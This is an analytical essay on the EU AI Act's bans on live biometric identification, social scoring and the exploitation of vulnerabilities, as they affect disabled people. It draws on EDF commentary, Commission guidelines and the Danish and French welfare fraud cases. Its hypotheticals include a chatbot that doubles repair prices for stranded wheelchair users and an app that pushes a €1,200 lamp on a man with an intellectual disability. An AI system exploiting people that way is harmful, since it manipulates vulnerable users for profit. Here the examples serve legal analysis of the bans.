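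Noori gives the example of Budapest Pride. In 2025, the Hungarian government criminalised participation in the parade and threatened to identify participants with facial recognition. Human rights organisations criticised the Commission for not intervening. Joining a parade is not one of the serious crimes on the Act's list, so identifying the marchers live would appear to be illegal, unless the government could show that the Act's national security exclusion applied. But Noori points out that the authorities could get around the ban by using recorded footage instead.

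The distinction between live and recorded footage makes sense for a kidnapping, where the police need to act quickly. But it gives protesters very little protection, because a marcher whom the police identify a week later is in just as much trouble. The EU's data protection authorities made a similar objection in an opinion that EDF quoted. They said that a system can identify thousands of people within hours, and that its intrusiveness does not always depend on whether it operates live.

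Another case in the guide is closer to EDF's concerns, although it comes from the United Kingdom, where the AI Act doesn't apply. Noori cites reports that British police passed information and videos of disabled protesters to the authorities that decide disability benefits, which put the protesters at risk of losing their payments. He mentions facial recognition in his heading but doesn't show that the police used it. With facial recognition, officials could check a whole crowd against a list of claimants, and Article 5(1)(h) would not prohibit this if they used recorded footage.

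## Social scoring and the exploitation of vulnerabilities

Social scoring means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them unfairly because of the rating. Exploitation of vulnerabilities means using a weakness that comes from someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to push them into harmful behaviour. The Commission's 2021 proposal already included bans on both, unlike emotion recognition, so campaigners argued about how wide these bans should be.

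### What changed after 2021

On 30 November 2021, 114 civil society organisations set out their demands in *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). EDF helped to draft the statement and signed it, more than a year before Noori joined. The main changes they wanted, and what they got, were:

| Issue | 2021 proposal | Civil society demand | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not score people | Public authorities | Private bodies too | Public and private bodies |
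| Scoring "over a certain period of time" | Required | Drop this condition | Still required |
| Whose vulnerabilities count | Age, physical or mental disability | Any sensitive or protected characteristic | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Harm from exploitation | Physical or psychological | No proof of harm needed | Significant harm, including financial harm |

Extending the ban to private bodies was a real gain. In a 2023 article, the European Disability Forum explained social scoring with the example of a system that analyses what people eat and how much alcohol they buy, then advises insurers on premiums and employers on hiring. The 2021 draft would not have stopped a private insurer from using such a system, but the final ban can. The European Commission gives a similar example of a life insurer setting premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank.

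Campaigners got a mixed result on harm. Financial loss now counts, which matters because many people who exploit others are after their money. But the harm must be "significant", a word the draft didn't contain. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it, whereas García Majado quotes the draft as covering only systems that exploit people "in order to" distort their behaviour.

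García Majado thinks the new category of social or economic situation may be meant to cover every ground of discrimination. The Commission reads it more narrowly, as including people in extreme poverty, ethnic and religious minorities, and sometimes migrants or people in debt, but not people who are simply lonely. Anyone outside the listed groups has to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

### Drinking habits and a benefit claim

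Article 5(1)(c) applies when someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that either happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

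The Commission reads several of these conditions broadly. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Worse treatment includes being picked out for an extra fraud inspection, even if the inspection causes no harm. The ban still applies to an agency that has an official approve each decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important role in it.

Noori illustrates the ban with a claim for disability benefits. The authority may use AI to assess the claimant's medical history and, where appropriate, social service files on the help she has received before. This is high-risk but legal. If the authority also looks for a history of heavy drinking and uses it to lower her entitlement, Noori thinks the ban applies, because drinking is irrelevant to whether she needs help to shower or use the toilet. Her drinking would be relevant if the service were helping her overcome alcohol dependency.

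His conclusion seems right, but the reason depends on where the information came from. If the authority bought supermarket data, the context is clearly unrelated. If her doctor recorded the drinking in the same medical file that the authority may lawfully read, the authority can argue that the context is related. It might add that heavy drinking can damage the nerves and make walking harder. But that would explain why she needs help, and she needs the same help whatever the cause. Cutting her support because she drinks would therefore still be unjustified, which is enough for the ban to apply.

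Civil society groups commented on the planned guidelines in a statement that the European Disability Forum published in January 2025. The guidelines that the Commission issued the following month include several examples from welfare. In one, a labour agency decides who gets help finding work partly on the basis of chronic illness and addiction, which the Commission treats as unrelated to that purpose. Poland abandoned a similar system after it was found unconstitutional. In another example, an agency scores families using factors such as the parents' mental health, and takes children away after minor lapses such as missed doctors' appointments.

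Many kinds of scoring remain legal. Banks can score borrowers on their income and debts, and welfare agencies can look for fraud using relevant, lawfully collected data. The Commission gives considerable weight to whether another law specifies which data an organisation may use. This makes the ban more predictable, but gives governments some room to avoid it by passing new laws. A law declaring drinking relevant to every disability claim would help the authority's case, although that law would itself have to comply with EU law, including the rules on fundamental rights.

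### Denmark's fraud models

Noori's most detailed real case is the Danish welfare agency Udbetaling Danmark. In November 2024, Amnesty International published a study of how the agency looks for benefit fraud. According to Noori, the system uses up to 60 algorithmic models to flag people for investigation, and Amnesty got partial access to four of them. Amnesty warned of discrimination against disabled people, people on low incomes, migrants, refugees and racially marginalised groups. It also described the amount of personal data involved as mass surveillance.

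In *EDF Update on AI and Disability* (2025), his newsletter for EDF, Noori reported Amnesty's argument that these practices resemble social scoring. The comparison is plausible because the agency combines large amounts of personal data, much of it sensitive, and flags people for investigation, which counts as unfavourable treatment under the Commission's interpretation. The Danish authorities deny that the ban covers their system, but Noori does not report their reasons. Their best argument is probably that checking whether benefits go to the right people is a legitimate aim, which the Commission accepts.

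The ban depends on what data each model uses and what happens to the people it flags, so mass surveillance or discrimination alone is not enough to settle whether a model is banned. A model that compares declared income with tax records is probably legal, but one that treats a foreign spouse as a sign of fraud probably isn't, since the Commission uses almost exactly that example. The agency has up to 60 models, so some could be legal and others banned. If a market surveillance authority investigated, the agency would have to show that its data was relevant and its treatment of people justified.

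Amnesty also criticised how officials assess whether disabled people need a personal assistant. One woman said that a social worker stayed in her home at all times, even while she showered, to measure how much help she needed. Noori reports that Amnesty considered this excessive and thought it added nothing to the assessment. This is perhaps the most disturbing part of the case, but a person rather than an AI system did the monitoring, so Article 5 doesn't cover it and banning all the fraud models wouldn't stop it.

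A French case fits the ban better in one respect. Noori describes how fourteen organisations, including the disability group APF France handicap, brought a legal challenge against an algorithm that the national family benefits fund uses to select people for checks. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports found that a disability may be enough to push someone over the threshold for investigation. The data may come from a related context, since a benefits agency has good reason to know that a claimant is disabled. But it is hard to justify treating disability as grounds for suspicion, because it is not misconduct.

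If the ban does not cover such systems, they still count as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. EDF had asked the EU to ban most AI that decides access to benefits, which would have made the line between relevant and irrelevant data much less important.

### Who can be exploited

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), has four cumulative conditions:

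- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation;
- this has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour;
- the distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the exploitation, the behaviour and the harm.

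Article 5(1)(a), the general ban on manipulation, protects everyone, but it requires a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique that appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require such a technique. It also doesn't require proof of impairment because, the Commission explains, the people it protects already have less capacity to make such decisions. The general ban applies when a technique works on people regardless of disability, although a victim's disability can make the harm more serious. Article 5(1)(b) applies instead when the system targets disabled people's vulnerabilities.

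Noori explains that a wheelchair user is not necessarily easier to deceive than anyone else, so the general ban will usually protect her. But a person with an intellectual disability may find it harder to recognise manipulation even after learning how it works, and Article 5(1)(b) exists for such people.

This usefully corrects the idea that every disabled person is gullible, but people can be exploited without being deceived. Suppose a repair company's chatbot learns that wheelchair users will pay almost anything when their chair breaks down, and it doubles the price whenever a customer mentions being stuck at home. The customer understands the offer and accepts it because she can't go anywhere until someone repairs her chair. The general ban may not help her, since the chatbot has told her the truth. Article 5(1)(b) might, because the Commission interprets it as covering physical vulnerabilities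 and people's limited capacity to resist exploitation as well as to recognise it.

Noori stresses that both bans can apply without any intent to manipulate or exploit, and calls the outcome the decisive factor. That is slightly too strong for Article 5(1)(b), which does not require anyone to intend the distortion but does require the system to make use of the vulnerability. The Commission says that a system that disadvantages poor people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But it does regard it as exploitation if the provider knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause significant harm, and does nothing to correct it.

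Inaccessible design doesn't count as exploitation either, as Noori points out. A blind customer might sign up for an expensive subscription because her screen reader couldn't read the price. She loses as much money as if a chatbot had targeted her, but the shop has not exploited her disability if it merely built a bad website. If the shop discovered the problem and kept the page because it increased sales, the Commission's reasoning about known discrimination would suggest that the shop did exploit her disability.

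### A chatbot that sells medical products

The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot for people with "mental disabilities" that exploits their "limited intellectual capacities" to sell them expensive medical products. This wording confuses mental health conditions with intellectual disability. Someone with depression may be vulnerable to a false promise of a cure, but not because of limited intelligence. Noori corrects this without comment by describing the users as people with intellectual disabilities. The guidelines are not binding in general, but the example has some weight because they bind the Commission itself unless it can justify departing from them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*.

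Suppose a man with an intellectual disability lives on benefits and uses such an app every day. The app has learned that users like him rarely question health advice, so it keeps recommending a €1,200 lamp until he buys one. The company has put the app on the market, the app has used a vulnerability caused by his disability, and he has bought something he would not otherwise have bought. Losing €1,200 is serious for someone on his income. This meets all four conditions, even if the company never programmed the app to do this.

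Now suppose the only difference is that the app sells him a single €12 box of herbal tea, which does him no harm. The ban does not apply because the harm is not significant. It probably still would not apply if 50,000 other users each bought a box, because the Commission considers the number of victims but also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. If he buys a box every week, he loses €624 in a year, and the case for applying the ban becomes stronger because cumulative effects count.

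### Is the bar for harm too high?

In the 2021 statement, the 114 civil society organisations argued that such conduct should be illegal whether or not it causes the victim any further harm. They reasoned that materially distorting someone's behaviour undermines their autonomy, which is already an impermissible harm. The man who bought the tea lost little money, but the app exploited his disability to make a sale.

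Conduct outside Article 5 can still be illegal under other laws. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and the Commission notes that this prohibition doesn't require significant harm. The company that sold the tea could therefore break consumer law without breaking the AI Act. Under the AI Act, a loss that is minor for most people may still count as significant for a disabled person, and the Commission recommends a precautionary approach when the potential harm to vulnerable groups is uncertain.

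Some distortion also seems harmless. The Commission mentions security training that sends employees fake phishing messages. This manipulates them without their knowledge, but only briefly and to teach them to spot real attacks. A ban with no harm condition would need an exception for this, and probably for other cases nobody has thought of yet.

The Commission reads all the bans narrowly because the fines are high and because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms. The fines are a weaker reason than they seem, since the Act sets only a maximum and authorities must consider the circumstances when they set a penalty. They could fine the tea seller far less. Companies do need to know in advance what is forbidden, but "significant harm" is itself so vague that they would still have to guess.

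Consumer law also leaves a gap where nothing is being sold. A local council might, for example, use a chatbot to persuade people with intellectual disabilities to give up an hour of support a week. Consumer law probably wouldn't apply, and an authority might not consider one lost hour significant. Equality or data protection law may help, but neither deals directly with manipulation. The objection is strongest in cases like this, and a lower threshold for public bodies and care providers would address it without affecting ordinary advertising.

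### The word "vulnerability"

Another objection is that the ban describes disabled people in a way that the CRPD rejects. The Convention treats disability as the result of interaction between a person's impairment and barriers in society. It also recognises disabled people's equal legal capacity and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. If the law treats them as easy to fool, officials and companies may find it easier to make decisions for them.

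Article 5(1)(b) is worded fairly carefully, since it refers to vulnerabilities "due to" disability and does not call disabled people vulnerable as a group. Noori likewise writes that having a disability is not enough for the ban to apply, because the system must exploit a vulnerability that arises from it. The CRPD requires states to protect disabled people from exploitation, so it can hardly rule out a law that does so. EDF doesn't seem to have objected to the word "vulnerabilities" in 2021, since the statement it helped to draft asked for more kinds of vulnerability to be covered. Adding gender, migration status and worker status would have made it clearer that anyone can become vulnerable in some situations.

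The guidelines are harder to defend. The Commission first defines disability partly in terms of barriers, much as the CRPD does, but then describes vulnerabilities as "inherent" to certain people and says that disabled people can be easier to influence "due to their impairment". The wording matters because the unreadable price is just bad design if vulnerability lies in the person, but if vulnerability comes from the interaction between a person and a barrier, the shop helped to create the vulnerability it profited from. A company that knowingly keeps a barrier because it profits from it should not be able to rely on the Commission's exclusion, though treating every inaccessible website as exploitation would go too far.
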